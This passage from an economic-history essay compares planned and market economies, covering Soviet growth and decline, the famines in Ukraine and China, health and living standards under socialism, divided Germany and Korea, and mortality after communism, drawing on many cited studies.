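Robert Allen's book *Farm to Factory* (2003) gives the favourable reading of the early decades. His summary of it, *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, ranks the Soviet Union just behind Japan among the developing economies of the twentieth century. Allen built a fifty-equation model to find out which policies mattered. In one simulation, factories hire only workers whose output covers their wages, investment favours consumer goods as it did in the 1920s, and output rises from 201 billion roubles in 1928 to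 241 billion in 1939. Moving investment into heavy industry raises the 1939 figure to 290 billion. Soft budgets, which let factories hire people whose output doesn't cover their wages, raise it to 348 billion, close to the actual 345 billion. Forcing peasants into collective farms, which led to famine, adds only 5%.

Soft budgets may have raised national output for a time, because the extra workers that factories hired produced little there but would have produced even less on overcrowded farms. This depends on Allen's assumption that hard budgets would have left these workers unemployed rather than in lower-paid industrial jobs. Any such gain would also come from using more labour, so it would end once everybody had a job.

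Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2017) are more critical in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, though they don't dispute the speed of the change. In slides for an earlier version, *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (2012), they report that output per head rose 80% between 1928 and 1940 and that farming's share of the workforce fell from 74% to 54%. To explain this change, they look for gaps between the data and a model of a free market. For example, if one more worker would produce twice as much in a factory as on a farm, something must be keeping him out of the factory.

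Using this method, Cheremukhin and colleagues find that monopoly power and barriers to new firms were the main things holding back industry under the tsars. Soviet industrialisation came mainly from reducing these obstacles, while productivity did significantly worse than before in both farming and industry. The market economy in this comparison therefore had weak competition. Monopolists keep prices up by producing less, so a planner can undo some of the damage by ordering factories to produce more, without making any of them more efficient.

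### Why growth slowed

*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) compared the Soviet Union with countries that had similar investment and schooling, and found that its growth over 1960–89 was the worst in the world. Nintil puts the gap at 2.43 percentage points a year, but notes that the period leaves out the earlier decades that Allen's case relies on.

Easterly and Fischer did not blame falling productivity growth, which they estimated as roughly constant. They blamed a low elasticity of substitution, meaning that machines could not easily replace workers. Martin Weitzman had proposed this explanation in 1970, with a formula that Allen reproduces:

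Y = A[0.639K^(−1.48) + 0.361L^(−1.48)]^(−1/1.48)

Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of technology. If capital and labour both start at 1 and only capital grows, the first doubling of capital raises output by 43%, the second by 21% and the third by 9%. In the more common formula, with an elasticity of 1 and a weight of 0.3 for capital, every doubling raises output by 23%. On Weitzman's figures, a country that has run out of spare workers soon gets very little from building more factories.

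Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, then found a mistake in the equation Easterly and Fischer had estimated. If technical progress slowed at the start of a decade, the equation also made the level of technology drop at once. A slowdown from 2.9% to 1.35% a year in 1960 would have cut it by about 14%. The output data show no such drop, so the equation fitted them best with nearly constant progress. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, reports that the correction raises the elasticity from 0.37 to 0.75. Technical progress then falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to −0.14% in 1980–87, though with much larger margins of error. In their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism and offered a modified model in which the elasticity is again low. But productivity growth falls steeply in that model too, so the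 original finding of constant progress no longer holds.

Allen thinks bad investment made the elasticity look lower than it was. From the 1960s, planners moved money from building new factories to reconstructing old ones. Adding capacity at an old steelworks cost 55% more than adding it on a new site. Plants in the Russian republic that received reconstruction money in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18%, although modernisation should have saved labour. Between 1975 and 1985, the steel industry's capital grew by 55% but its output by only 10%. Coal mining used 62% more capital and a quarter more workers to produce 4% more coal, because the best seams were running out and planners insisted on mining in Siberia rather than importing. Allen adds that the arms race drew researchers away from civilian industry, which may explain up to half of the slowdown.

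In his view, managers carried out the plans, and the plans were foolish. Yet his evidence also supports Hayek. Planners could not reliably tell how much capacity a reconstructed plant had gained or how many workers it needed, so managers used the money to build up reserves. Most factories had no meters to record their energy use. In 1980 the Soviet economy consumed 0.95 tonnes of oil equivalent per $1,000 of output, against 0.74 in Canada, which has a similar climate. By 1988 Canada's figure had fallen to 0.64, while the Soviet figure had risen to 0.99.

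This explanation may not apply to the rest of the bloc. Compared with earlier research, Vonyo and Klein attribute more of the relative decline of Eastern Europe's smaller socialist countries to slower growth of inputs, including shorter working hours, and less to productivity.

### Close to a low frontier

Some findings seem to contradict this. *Measuring enterprise efficiency in the Soviet Union* (Danilin, Materov, Rosefielde and Lovell, 1985) compared cotton-refining enterprises with the best performers among them. The average enterprise produced about 93% of what the industry's best practice would have yielded from the same inputs. Peter Murrell reviewed studies of this kind in 1991 and found planned economies about as efficient as market ones. He also covered estimates of how much Soviet output would rise if inputs were moved to better uses. According to a summary quoted on Nintil, the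 highest was 10%, far below the 40–60% that Hsieh and Klenow later estimated for India.

The method measures distance from a frontier drawn through the best Soviet enterprises. If the best Soviet mill makes 100 bales with a given set of inputs and the average mill makes 93, the average mill scores 93%, even if a foreign mill makes 200 with the same inputs. Soviet institutions tended to keep factories at similar levels of efficiency. Factories got their equipment from the same ministry and their materials by the same norms, and the ratchet penalized any that pulled ahead. Adopting new methods was also risky because it interrupted production and endangered the bonus. Brezhnev complained that managers avoided innovation "as the devil shies away from incense", although Allen describes cement plants that experimented a good deal.

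The scores also depend on which factories are measured against the same frontier. Meyer Escoe (1996), in *The Efficiency of Soviet Industry*, found large differences when she measured every Soviet republic against one standard, and generally higher efficiency when she measured each against its own. *Exploring a Regional Technical Efficiency Frontier in the Former USSR* found substantial and rising inefficiency in data from a Siberian province for 1971–90. It suggests that the earlier methods made planned economies look better than they were. But even the highest scores are compatible with a large loss from the lack of selection. American plants in the same industry differ in productivity by almost two to one, partly because some have found improvements that the others haven't yet copied.

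### Catching up and closing down

In *How Progress Ends* (2025), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that central direction works well for spreading existing technology but badly for developing new technology. A planner can copy a foreign steelworks, but nobody can order an invention whose use is still unknown. A single hierarchy is likely to reject such an invention, while one of many independent investors might back it. The timing of Soviet growth fits this argument quite well. Soviet planners bought American factory designs and hired American engineers in the 1930s, and growth slowed in the 1970s, as computers and flexible production began to replace the mass production the system was built for.

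The Soviet Union stopped catching up while there was still plenty to copy. In 1960 its output per head was 35% of the American level and Japan's was 30%. By 1973 Japan had reached 61% and the Soviet Union only 36%. Large coastal steelworks were a known technology by then, and Soviet planners built eight big new mills in the 1960s and 1970s, but they did not close the old ones. Soviet engineers did reach the frontier in rockets, where rival design bureaus competed for orders and the leadership could measure the results against American ones. Frey is probably right that planning is poor at exploration, but Soviet planning ran into trouble before growth required exploration, when it came to depend on moving people out of bad factories rather than building more.

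In *The Soviet Economy, 1917-1991*, Harrison (2017) judges the Soviet economy average in income per head but successful at building national power, which was what its rulers wanted. Russian output per head was at the world mean in 1913 and again in 2008, and 40–50% above it for much of the Cold War. The Soviet Union out-produced Germany in supplying a mass army during the Second World War, and afterwards built atomic weapons and missiles. On an index of national capability that political scientists use, Russia ranked third in 1913, and the Soviet Union ranked second after the war and overtook the United States around 1970.

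The index combines total and urban population, soldiers, military spending, steel production and energy consumption. It doesn't measure efficiency, so a factory that burns twice the fuel it needs raises its country's score. This makes the index a flawed measure of an economy. But an army needs tanks however much they cost to make, so a wasteful steelworks that would go bankrupt in a market can still help a state compete with other states.

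## Command economies: living conditions

A Soviet factory had no cheaper rivals, so its director was under no market pressure to save on wages or safety. If competition among firms is the main threat to human welfare, people under central planning should have lived better than people in other countries with similar incomes. In some respects they did for a few decades, but command economies also had the two deadliest famines of the twentieth century.

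### Ukraine, 1932–33

From late 1929 the Soviet government forced peasants onto large collective farms, and by the summer of 1932 more than 60% of rural households belonged to one. Under a system known as procurement, the state took a quota of their grain to feed the cities, sell abroad and store in reserves.

*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) lists estimates of between 5 and 10.8 million famine deaths in the whole Soviet Union. Between 2.6 and 3.9 million people died in Ukraine, roughly 8% to 12% of its population, compared with 1.5% to 3% of the population in Russia.

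The 1931 harvest was poor, but the Soviet government did not lower its demands for grain. Hungry peasants ate their seed, which contributed to a smaller harvest the next year. Ukraine's grain output fell from 16.8 million tonnes in 1931 to 9.1 million in 1932, while procurement fell from 7.3 million to 4.2 million.

| Ukraine after the 1932 harvest | Grain per person per day |
|---|---|
| Left in the countryside after procurement | 0.5 kg |
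| Need, by official Soviet guidelines | 0.778 kg |
| Countryside, if the state had taken nothing | 1.01 kg |
| Town and country together, if all the grain had stayed in Ukraine | 0.79 kg |

The other republics grew about 1 kg of grain per person per day, so nobody there needed Ukrainian grain to survive. The margin for Ukraine as a whole was thin, and storage losses of about 5% would have eliminated it. But the guidelines allowed for physical work, and people can survive on less. In January 1933, as deaths approached their peak, Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving.

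Historians disagree about why Ukraine suffered so much more than Russia. Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum have described the famine as a deliberate attack on Ukraine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft blame bad weather in a region that depended on farming, and nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians.

Markevich and colleagues tested both explanations on nineteen provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Harvest per head had no clear connection with deaths. But among provinces with similar harvests and similar urban populations, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had more deaths. The estimated gap between an entirely Ukrainian province and one with no Ukrainians was 51 deaths per thousand people. The pattern also held outside Ukraine. The state took more grain from Ukrainian areas than from other areas with similar harvests, which accounts for about half of the extra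 deaths.

They calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, famine deaths would have been 92% lower in Ukraine and 77% lower across the three republics. No records give deaths by ethnicity, so these figures come from comparing places. They would be too high if Ukrainian areas differed from others in some other way the study missed. The evidence of bias in procurement is more direct and doesn't depend on these figures.

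Policy probably caused much of the fall in the harvest too. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* summarises earlier research by Natalya Naumenko, who found that the weather does not predict Ukraine's harvest losses. Among districts with similar land and weather, those with more households on collective farms had more deaths.

### China, 1959–61

China's famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, almost all of them in the countryside. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) found that the countryside had enough food on average to prevent it. Grain output per head fell about 15% in 1959. After procurement, rural people had an average of 2,329 calories a day, when they needed about 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy children. The state would have had to take 73% of the 1959 harvest, several times the share in official records,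 to push the average below the survival level.

The death toll could only have been so high if some places had far less food than others. Yet death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per head, a pattern that appeared only in the famine years. Meng and colleagues attribute this to how officials set grain quotas. Officials fixed each province's quota in advance from its past harvests, took a larger share from the more productive provinces, and could not easily change the quota when a harvest failed.

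Suppose one province normally grows 400 kg of grain per person and another grows 300 kg. Planners want to leave each with 250 kg, so they set quotas of 150 kg and 50 kg. If both harvests fall by a fifth and the quotas stay the same, the first province grows 320 kg and keeps 170 kg, while the second grows 240 kg and keeps 190 kg. People in the more productive province have less to eat, even though it grows more grain per person.

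Using data from nineteen provinces, Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32% to 43% of the deaths. They cite another study that attributes about 16% to the zeal of provincial leaders. Peasants could do little to protect themselves, because the state had banned private grain stores, made them eat in communal kitchens and stopped them from moving away.

Deaths peaked in early 1960, but the government began a systematic response only that summer. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and drew down 30 million tonnes of reserves. Those reserves could have fed more than 350 million people for a year at the survival level of 804 calories a day.

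### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever happened in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He reasons that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort, and that a government facing elections, an opposition and independent newspapers has to make that effort (quoted in Myhrvold-Hanssen, *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, 2003). The government can also learn from newspapers which districts are short of food. China's inflexible quotas did so much damage partly because the government could not respond quickly to bad harvests.

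Sen mainly compares India with China. India's last substantial famine, in Bengal, came four years before British rule ended, according to an extract published by ThePrint. Bengal had markets, but rural labourers starved partly because they could not afford grain from regions with a surplus. Famine occurred in both market and planned economies where the government didn't have to answer to the people going hungry.

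Sen's claim is too strong as stated. Myhrvold-Hanssen objects that democratic India had a famine in Bihar in 1966–67, and other critics point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these cases refute Sen depends largely on how many people a famine must kill to count as substantial. *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* supports a weaker version of the claim with data on poorer countries from 1972 to 2000. It finds that famine deaths can occur in democracies but are likely to be lower than in autocracies. The World Peace Foundation reached a similar conclusion from about 2,500 country-years of African data.

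Sen's argument suggests that competition can also protect people. In an election, a politician who ignores hunger may lose office to one who promises to deal with it, a risk that Stalin and Mao did not face.

### Health, schooling and jobs

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union rapidly improved its people's health. Because Soviet economic statistics are unreliable, *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union* (Brainerd, 2010) uses archival data on infant deaths, along with children's heights, which reflect nutrition and disease.

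Before the Second World War, the average height of children in Moscow and Leningrad was at or below the 20th percentile on American growth charts, so at least 80% of American children of the same age were taller. Between about 1945 and 1969, the average height of Soviet children rose from roughly the 10th percentile to the 40th. Russian men born in 1970 averaged nearly 177 cm as adults, as tall as American men. Short and tall people gained similar amounts, so the improvement reached well beyond the elite.

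Infant mortality in Russia fell from over 200 deaths per thousand births in 1940 to 26.6 in 1965. Soviet doctors did not count some very premature babies who died within a week. Including them would raise the rate by about a quarter but hardly change the trend. By 1965 Russian women lived almost as long as American women, and Russian men died only 2.5 years earlier than American men.

Brainerd thinks free health care, which controlled infectious disease well, probably contributed to the improvement, along with better food and schooling. Soviet censuses counted 57% of people aged 9 to 49 as literate in 1926 and 87% in 1939. Between 1939 and 1959, the share of women with at least a secondary education rose from 9% to 35%.

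Some market economies that had been at a similar level of development in 1950 also achieved such results. Greek men gained height at the same rate as Russian men, and Spanish and Italian men slightly faster. Rapid Soviet growth also did not always improve health. Boys born in Moscow and Kharkov in the late 1930s were about as tall as boys born there ten to twenty years earlier, although industry had expanded enormously in between.

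The post-war improvement had largely stopped by about 1970. Male life expectancy began to fall as early as 1965, and by 1980 Russian men lived nearly 8.5 years less than American men. Infant mortality rose in the early 1970s. Some demographers attribute this to better registration of deaths in the less developed republics, but the archives also show a 14% increase between 1971 and 1975 in Moscow, where registration was already good. Alcohol sales per head had almost doubled during the 1960s, and pollution and shortages of medicine may also have harmed health. The statistical agency stopped publishing infant mortality rates in 1974, which made it harder for anyone outside the government to press for a remedy.

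Soviet workers had unusually secure jobs, because ministries kept loss-making factories open and directors hoarded labour. While the capitalist world was in the Great Depression, Stalin told a conference of industrial managers that the Soviet Union would never have millions of unemployed (*The Tasks of Business Executives*, 1931). But under a decree of 1940, which remained in force until 1956, workers could go to prison for leaving a job without permission. Shoppers also spent much of their free time looking for goods and standing in queues.

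### Comparing countries at the same income

Shirley Cereseto and Howard Waitzkin (1986) made the best-known case that living conditions were better in socialist countries, in the *American Journal of Public Health*. They compared 123 countries on measures such as infant deaths, life expectancy, nutrition, doctors and literacy. When they matched countries by income per head, the socialist ones did better in 28 of 30 comparisons. The Los Angeles Times article *Quality of Life Higher in Socialist Nations, Study Says* reported that the differences were largest among poor countries.

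*Does 'Science' Prove Mises Wrong on Socialism?* (2024), published by the free-market group FEE, lists objections to the study. Socialist governments supplied much of the data and had reasons to exaggerate. There is evidence, for instance, that Cuban doctors recorded some early infant deaths as late fetal deaths. The study counted Burma and Syria as capitalist, although their governments had taken over much of the economy. Many of the capitalist countries, but almost none of the socialist ones, were in Africa, where war and geography may explain poor health.

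These are reasonable complaints, but false records can't explain all of the Soviet gains. Russian adults measured after 1991 had grown taller. FEE also accuses Cereseto and Waitzkin of deliberate bias for leaving out rich capitalist countries. Cereseto and Waitzkin explained that no socialist country was rich enough for comparison.

That absence points to the most serious problem, which is that socialism may itself have kept countries poor. Bergh, Bjornskov and Kouba (2025), in *The growth consequences of socialism*, estimate that developing countries that turned socialist lost about 2 to 2.5 percentage points of growth a year, and that a typical socialist period lasted fifteen years. That would leave a country about 25% to 30% poorer than it would otherwise have been. Suppose its income is $1,450 a head instead of $2,000. Matching on income compares it with other countries at $1,450 and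 so ignores whatever health care the missing $550 would have bought.

Even at equal income, the estimated advantage of planned economies depends on which other variables a study controls for. Burkett (1985), in *Systemic influences on the physical quality of life*, calculated the highest and lowest estimates that different choices of these controls could produce. His central estimates favoured socialism, but for many countries the range included zero. Planned economies may well have got somewhat more basic health and schooling out of a given income, but they had less income and spent a large part of it on goods that households could not consume.

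### Why consumption stayed low

In the mid-1970s, the average Soviet citizen probably consumed no more than a third as much as the average American. This was partly because output was low and partly because the leaders prioritized other uses for it, with investment alone taking well over 30% of output by the 1960s.

Soviet military spending was a few per cent of output in the late 1920s and, by Western estimates, roughly 15% by 1940. The CIA first estimated the share for the early 1970s at 6–8%, then raised it to 11–13% in 1976 because its analysts had learned that Soviet weapons factories were much less efficient than they had assumed. The same weapons therefore used up about twice as much of the country's output as the agency had thought. Its estimates for the 1980s reached 15% or more.

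A poorer state has to spend a larger share of its output to match a richer rival's military. If two rivals spend the same amount on their armies and one economy is half the size of the other, the smaller spends 12% of its output when the larger spends 6%. Competition between economic systems can therefore place the heaviest burden on people in inefficient countries, whether or not it removes their governments.

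Stalin described almost exactly this pressure in a 1931 speech to industrial managers. He listed the Mongols, Turks, Swedes, Poles, British, French and Japanese as past conquerors of a backward Russia. He said the country was fifty or a hundred years behind its rivals and had ten years to catch up, and warned, "Either we do it, or we shall go under." Germany invaded ten years and four months later, and the new heavy industry helped the Soviet Union survive.

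Stalin's speech is weak evidence that the leaders held consumption down because rivalry with other states forced them to, as a cheap competitor forces a garment maker to hold down wages. He was explaining to managers why they must raise output by 45%, after they had raised it by 25% the year before instead of the planned 31–32%. He also told them that their duty to the workers of the world was higher than national defence. At the time, Japan had not yet invaded Manchuria and Hitler was not in power. A ruler who wanted to silence complaints about living standards would have had good reason to talk about foreign enemies.

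The famines are hard to explain as a response to foreign rivals, because they destroyed what a state needs to compete. The Soviet famine killed millions of farm workers and potential soldiers. Farm output recovered sooner than the rural population did, and the allocation of tractors suggests that planners used machines to replace the lost labour. Collectivisation also added little to output in Allen's simulation. China's harvest fell again in 1960, partly because the survivors were weak and had eaten their seed, and China had to import grain, which it had been exporting to pay for industrial equipment. The leaders may have feared their rivals and miscalculated, but because they were unaccountable, they could continue their policies for months after the results were plain.

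Stalin may have been more worried about losing power at home. In August 1932 he wrote that the government "could lose Ukraine", after about fifty local party committees there had spoken out against the grain quotas. Markevich and colleagues tentatively suggest that the Bolsheviks repressed Ukrainians to control agriculture. This would fit Alexander's broader claim, since the famine would then be part of a contest for power, though not a contest over efficiency.

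External rivalry explains high investment and military spending fairly well, but it left governments more choice than Stalin admitted. Soviet household consumption per head grew at least as fast as in the rich market economies between 1950 and 1980, during the arms race with the United States. Children grew taller in most regions of England and Wales during the Second World War, when competition between states was most dangerous. They also grew taller in Moscow, which Brainerd thinks may be because rationing shared food more equally. The British government was also fighting for survival, but it had to answer to Parliament and the newspapers.

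## Comparisons of divided countries and of countries that changed system

Germany and Korea are better tests of planning than the Soviet Union and the United States, because each was a single nation until the 1940s, when it split into a planned half and a market half. The Soviet Union and the United States differed in wealth, climate and history long before 1917, so we can't tell from comparing them how much of the later gap came from planning. A country that changes its system can also be compared with itself before and after the change.

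Such comparisons can still mislead. The two halves may have differed before the split, people may move between them, and foreign powers may treat one half worse than the other. Political systems usually change along with economic ones, so researchers may blame planning for harm caused by dictatorship.

### Germany

Before the Second World War, income per head was similar in what became East and West Germany. According to *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020), the East's GDP per head was less than half of the West's by the time communism collapsed. Just after reunification, labour productivity in the East was about a third of the Western level, partly because much of the East's equipment was useless to firms that had to sell in a market.

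Becker and colleagues warn against treating Germany's division as a natural experiment, because the regions on either side of the border already differed. Allied planners drew the border in 1944 along old provincial boundaries.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the workforce, 1925 | 47% | 36% |
| Self-employed share, 1925 | 19% | 27% |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 10% | 5% |
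| Sales per manufacturing employee, 1936 (West = 100) | 84 | 100 |
| War damage, dismantling, reparations and occupation costs per head, in Reichsmarks | 2,784 | 1,611 |
| Industrial capital in 1948 (1936 = 100) | 69 | over 100 |

About a fifth of East Germans moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Among the migrants who had been working in 1939, 61% had more than basic schooling, compared with 39% of local West Germans.

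These differences matter a good deal for studies of attitudes, because a region that voted communist in 1924 might favour state intervention in 1990 anyway. They explain less of the productivity gap. With capital's usual weight of about a third, losing 31% of it lowers output by about 12%. If the East had never replaced that capital and its 1936 disadvantage had lasted, its output per worker would have been roughly 74% of the Western level (0.84 × 0.88), but it was actually about 33%. Emigration and the Western embargo on advanced technology must account for some of the rest, but they seem unlikely to account for most of it.

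East Germany got around the embargo partly by stealing technology. Its secret police, the Stasi, logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West between 1968 and 1989. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used these records to test whether an East German industry caught up with its West German counterpart after the Stasi received more information about it. They controlled for each industry's patents and how far behind it had been. They estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

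In an earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) put West German total factor productivity in 1989 at about 2.9 times the East German level on average, and at 5.2 times in electronics. Without the stolen technology, the electronics figure would have been 6.6. The estimated effect of espionage was, if anything, larger when the study used only changes caused by informants who suddenly stopped reporting, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect spies favouring industries that were about to improve anyway. Espionage also tended to displace East Germany's own research. The planned economy therefore owed some of its efficiency to technology copied from competitors in market economies, which would not have been available if every economy had been planned.

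The health gap opened much later than the productivity gap. Male life expectancy was 65.1 years in East Germany in 1952–53 and 64.6 in West Germany in 1949–51, and the difference among women was similarly small (Mühlichen 2018). By 1988, life expectancy in East Germany was almost three years lower than in West Germany for women and about two and a half years lower for men, according to the Max Planck Society's *A longer life thanks to reunification*.

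Grigoriev and Pechholdová (2017), in *Health Convergence Between East and West Germany*, examined these differences by cause of death, including causes whose records officials had kept in a secret archive. East Germany cut deaths from infectious diseases by about nine-tenths between 1960 and 1990, but it made little progress against heart disease until the 1980s, while the West was adopting new drugs and treatments. The socialist health service thus did well at cheap, standard measures such as vaccination, but badly once progress required a steady supply of new technology.

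After reunification, East German life expectancy caught up with the West's much faster than productivity did. The gap in life expectancy shrank from 2.5 years to less than one by 2000, and by 2011 Western women lived only a month longer than Eastern women. Economic convergence stalled after an initial surge. East Germans could live as long as West Germans without becoming as productive because they had joined a rich welfare state that paid for their pensions and hospitals. In the Max Planck Society's *Three hours of life per euro*, the demographer Tobias Vogt links the gain in life expectancy to this public spending. Diets, cars and much else changed at the same time, so the evidence does not support a figure as precise as the one in the title.

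### Korea

The income gap between the two Koreas has grown much wider. Time's *Are South Koreans Really Bigger Than North Koreans?* reports an estimate that GDP per head in 2002 was twelve times higher in the South. South Korea's central bank now estimates the ratio at nearly thirty to one. North Korea publishes almost no usable accounts, so all such figures depend on guesses about quantities and on the prices used to value them.

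Height is easier to check. *Height and living standards in North Korea, 1930s–1980s* (Pak, Schwekendiek and Kim, 2011) compares the adult heights of 6,512 refugees from the North with those of Southerners. Refugees born before the division were taller than Southerners of the same age, but every group born later was shorter. Over the whole period, heights hardly rose in the North but rose a lot in the South.

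Refugees aren't typical Northerners. The *North Korean refugee health in South Korea (NORNS) study* describes an exodus that began in about 1998, after years of famine, made up largely of people looking for food or a better life. Many came from poor provinces near the Chinese border, so they may well have been shorter than the average Northerner. But escaping also takes money and strength, which would favour taller people. Neither bias easily explains the reversal, since older refugees had escaped too and were taller than their Southern peers. And the famine of the 1990s can't have stunted people born in the 1950s.

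The Korean comparison provides less clear evidence about markets. South Korea was a dictatorship for most of the period up to 1987, and its government steered bank loans to favoured industries. The exporters it favoured still had to find buyers abroad, which gave the government a test of their performance that Soviet ministries lacked. North Korea also had one of the world's largest armies relative to its population, so its people's short stature is evidence about a poor, militarised dictatorship as well as about planning.

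### Twenty-two countries that turned socialist

Two divided nations are a small sample. Bergh and colleagues studied 22 developing countries that adopted socialism after 1950, including Tanzania, Ethiopia and Nicaragua. They counted a country as socialist if its government called itself socialist and had nationalised most means of production.

Bergh and colleagues compare a country's growth in its socialist years with its growth in other years, after removing changes that affected all countries in the same year. They also adjust for starting income, population, trade, government spending, the price of investment goods and democracy. If a country grew 3% a year before socialism and 1% during it, while growth elsewhere stayed the same, the estimated loss would be two percentage points a year. They estimate an actual loss of 2 to 2.5 points a year, and slightly larger losses in output per worker.

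Governments might have turned to socialism because their economies were already heading for a slowdown. To check this, Bergh and colleagues treated a similar neighbour as if it had turned socialist instead, such as Togo in place of Ghana. They found no statistically significant slowdown in these neighbours. Among developing countries, though, the neighbours did grow about one percentage point slower, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out some economic problems shared across the region.

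A second method, which does not compare countries that turned socialist with those that had already done so, gave losses of 2.4 to 2.7 points in the first five years and 1.5 to 2 points afterwards.

War is a bigger problem for the estimate, because Angola, Mozambique and Ethiopia fought civil wars through much of their socialist periods and the main calculations include no measure of war. Socialism may have helped to cause some of these wars, but foreign powers also armed both sides. The definition is also debatable, since it covers Senegal under Léopold Senghor, a moderate who stayed close to France. Dropping any single country made little difference to the result.

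The Soviet Union grew by investing more, but investment rates fell in these countries. They had the inefficiency of planning without the rapid factory building that partly offset it in the Soviet Union in the 1930s.

Slovenia did better for a while under the Yugoslav version of socialism, in which workers formally managed firms that sold in markets. In *The boulevard of broken dreams?*, Spruk, Kovac and Garoupa (2025) compared Slovenia with a weighted mix of market economies chosen to represent it without socialism. They found that Slovenia's growth at first departed only temporarily from that of the mix, then collapsed in the 1980s.

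### China after 1978

China is missing from these estimates because Bergh and colleagues record no change of system there in the period they studied. The Communist Party stayed in power, and reform began on farms that remained collective property.

Under the old system, a team of perhaps thirty households farmed together and divided the proceeds by work points. A household whose extra effort produced another 100 kg of grain received little more than 3 kg. Under the household responsibility system, each household farmed its own plot, delivered a fixed quota and kept or sold the rest, so the same effort earned it the full 100 kg. Almost no teams used this system in 1979, but nearly all did by the end of 1983.

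*Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (Lin, 1992) estimated the effect of the new system from differences in when provinces adopted it. Crop output rose about 42% between 1978 and 1984, and the paper attributed nearly half of the increase to the new system. The state had also raised crop prices, and farmers were using more fertiliser. *The Impact of China's Economic Reforms on Agricultural Productivity Growth* (McMillan, Whalley and Zhu, 1989) separated the effects of prices and incentives, and attributed 78% of the rise in productivity to incentives.

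Selection had very little to do with this gain. No farm went bankrupt and no efficient farmer bought out his neighbours, since nobody could buy land. The same people worked harder and more sensibly once they could keep what they produced. Lin also found that the gain came from a single change, and growth in crop output slowed sharply after 1984, when there were no more teams to convert.

The effect on poverty was very large by most measures. The World Bank estimates that 88% of Chinese people lived on less than $1.90 a day in 1981 and under 1% in 2015. *China's (Uneven) Progress Against Poverty* (Ravallion and Chen, 2007) used a lower poverty line based on Chinese prices and found a fall from 53% in 1981 to 8% in 2001. About half of that fall came in the first few years, when farming was changing fastest.

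Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel (2023) dispute this history in *Capitalist Reforms and Extreme Poverty in China*. They argue that a general price index misses how cheaply the socialist state supplied food and housing. They instead measured extreme poverty by whether people could afford a basket of basic necessities, and found that it averaged only 5.6% in the 1980s, then rose to 68% in 1995, after the government had freed food prices.

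They are probably right that $1.90 a day meant something different in an economy with subsidised rations. But most poor people were farmers, who grew much of their own food and had limited access to the rations that city residents received. Low official prices also don't help people when shops have nothing to sell. And a poverty rate of 68% in 1995 is hard to reconcile with household surveys, which show that rural people had much higher real incomes and ate more meat than in 1981. But the reforms did remove some protection. Village health insurance had depended on the collectives' income, and it largely collapsed when households began farming for themselves.

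### Leaving communism

Most of the Soviet bloc changed faster than China and suffered much more at first. Bergh and colleagues estimate that in the five years after leaving socialism, countries from the Soviet sphere grew 3.9 percentage points a year slower than they otherwise would have. The study associates socialism itself with a smaller loss of 2.5 points a year. In other countries the loss after leaving was 1.7 points, so they were already doing better than under socialism.

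Some of the lost output, such as tanks and machinery nobody wanted, was worth little, but the rise in deaths was real. In *Autopsy on an Empire* (2005), Elizabeth Brainerd and David Cutler report that life expectancy among Russian men fell by more than six years between 1989 and 1994. They found that heavier drinking and stress about the future could explain part of the fall, while worse diets and medical care explained little. In *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (2013), Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller argue that the campaign of the late 1980s had only postponed many of these deaths. It kept heavy drinkers alive, and they began dying after it ended, which happened to be when communism ended.

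*Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) attributed the rise in deaths after communism to economic policy. It compared death rates among working-age men across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. It defined mass privatisation as the transfer of at least a quarter of a country's large state firms to private owners within two years, using vouchers or giveaways. Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8% rise in deaths. Unemployment seemed to be part of the reason, since Soviet-type firms had often provided clinics and housing as well as wages. The association between privatisation and deaths was weak or absent where many people belonged to churches, unions or clubs.

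In *Did Post-Communist Privatization Increase Mortality?* (2011), John Earle and Scott Gehlbach reanalysed the data and found that the link disappeared when they recalculated which countries had privatised in this way, allowed a short delay before the policy could affect health, or accounted for each country's underlying trend in deaths. They also found no higher mortality in the Russian regions that had privatised more. The Czech Republic fits the original claim poorly, because it gave away firms through vouchers and life expectancy rose. Stuckler and colleagues could answer that Czechs had strong social ties, but this explanation is hard to test with only about two dozen countries.

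Azarova and colleagues (2017) therefore compared 25 towns within Russia that each depended on one main industry. For *The Effect of Rapid Privatisation on Mortality in Mono-Industrial Towns in Post-Soviet Russia*, interviewers asked residents about the lives and deaths of their relatives. After adjustment for age, drinking, smoking, education and poverty, the death rate among working-age men was 13% higher in towns that privatised quickly than in towns that privatised more slowly, with a margin of error from 1% to 26%.

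This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, because all the towns shared one national government, one currency and one history of alcohol policy. But the towns were not randomly assigned to fast privatisation, and relatives were recalling events up to two decades old. Even if the 13% is right, it accounts for only a small part of Russia's crisis, since men in the slower towns were dying early too. It also measures the harm of privatising quickly rather than slowly, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the state had kept the factories.

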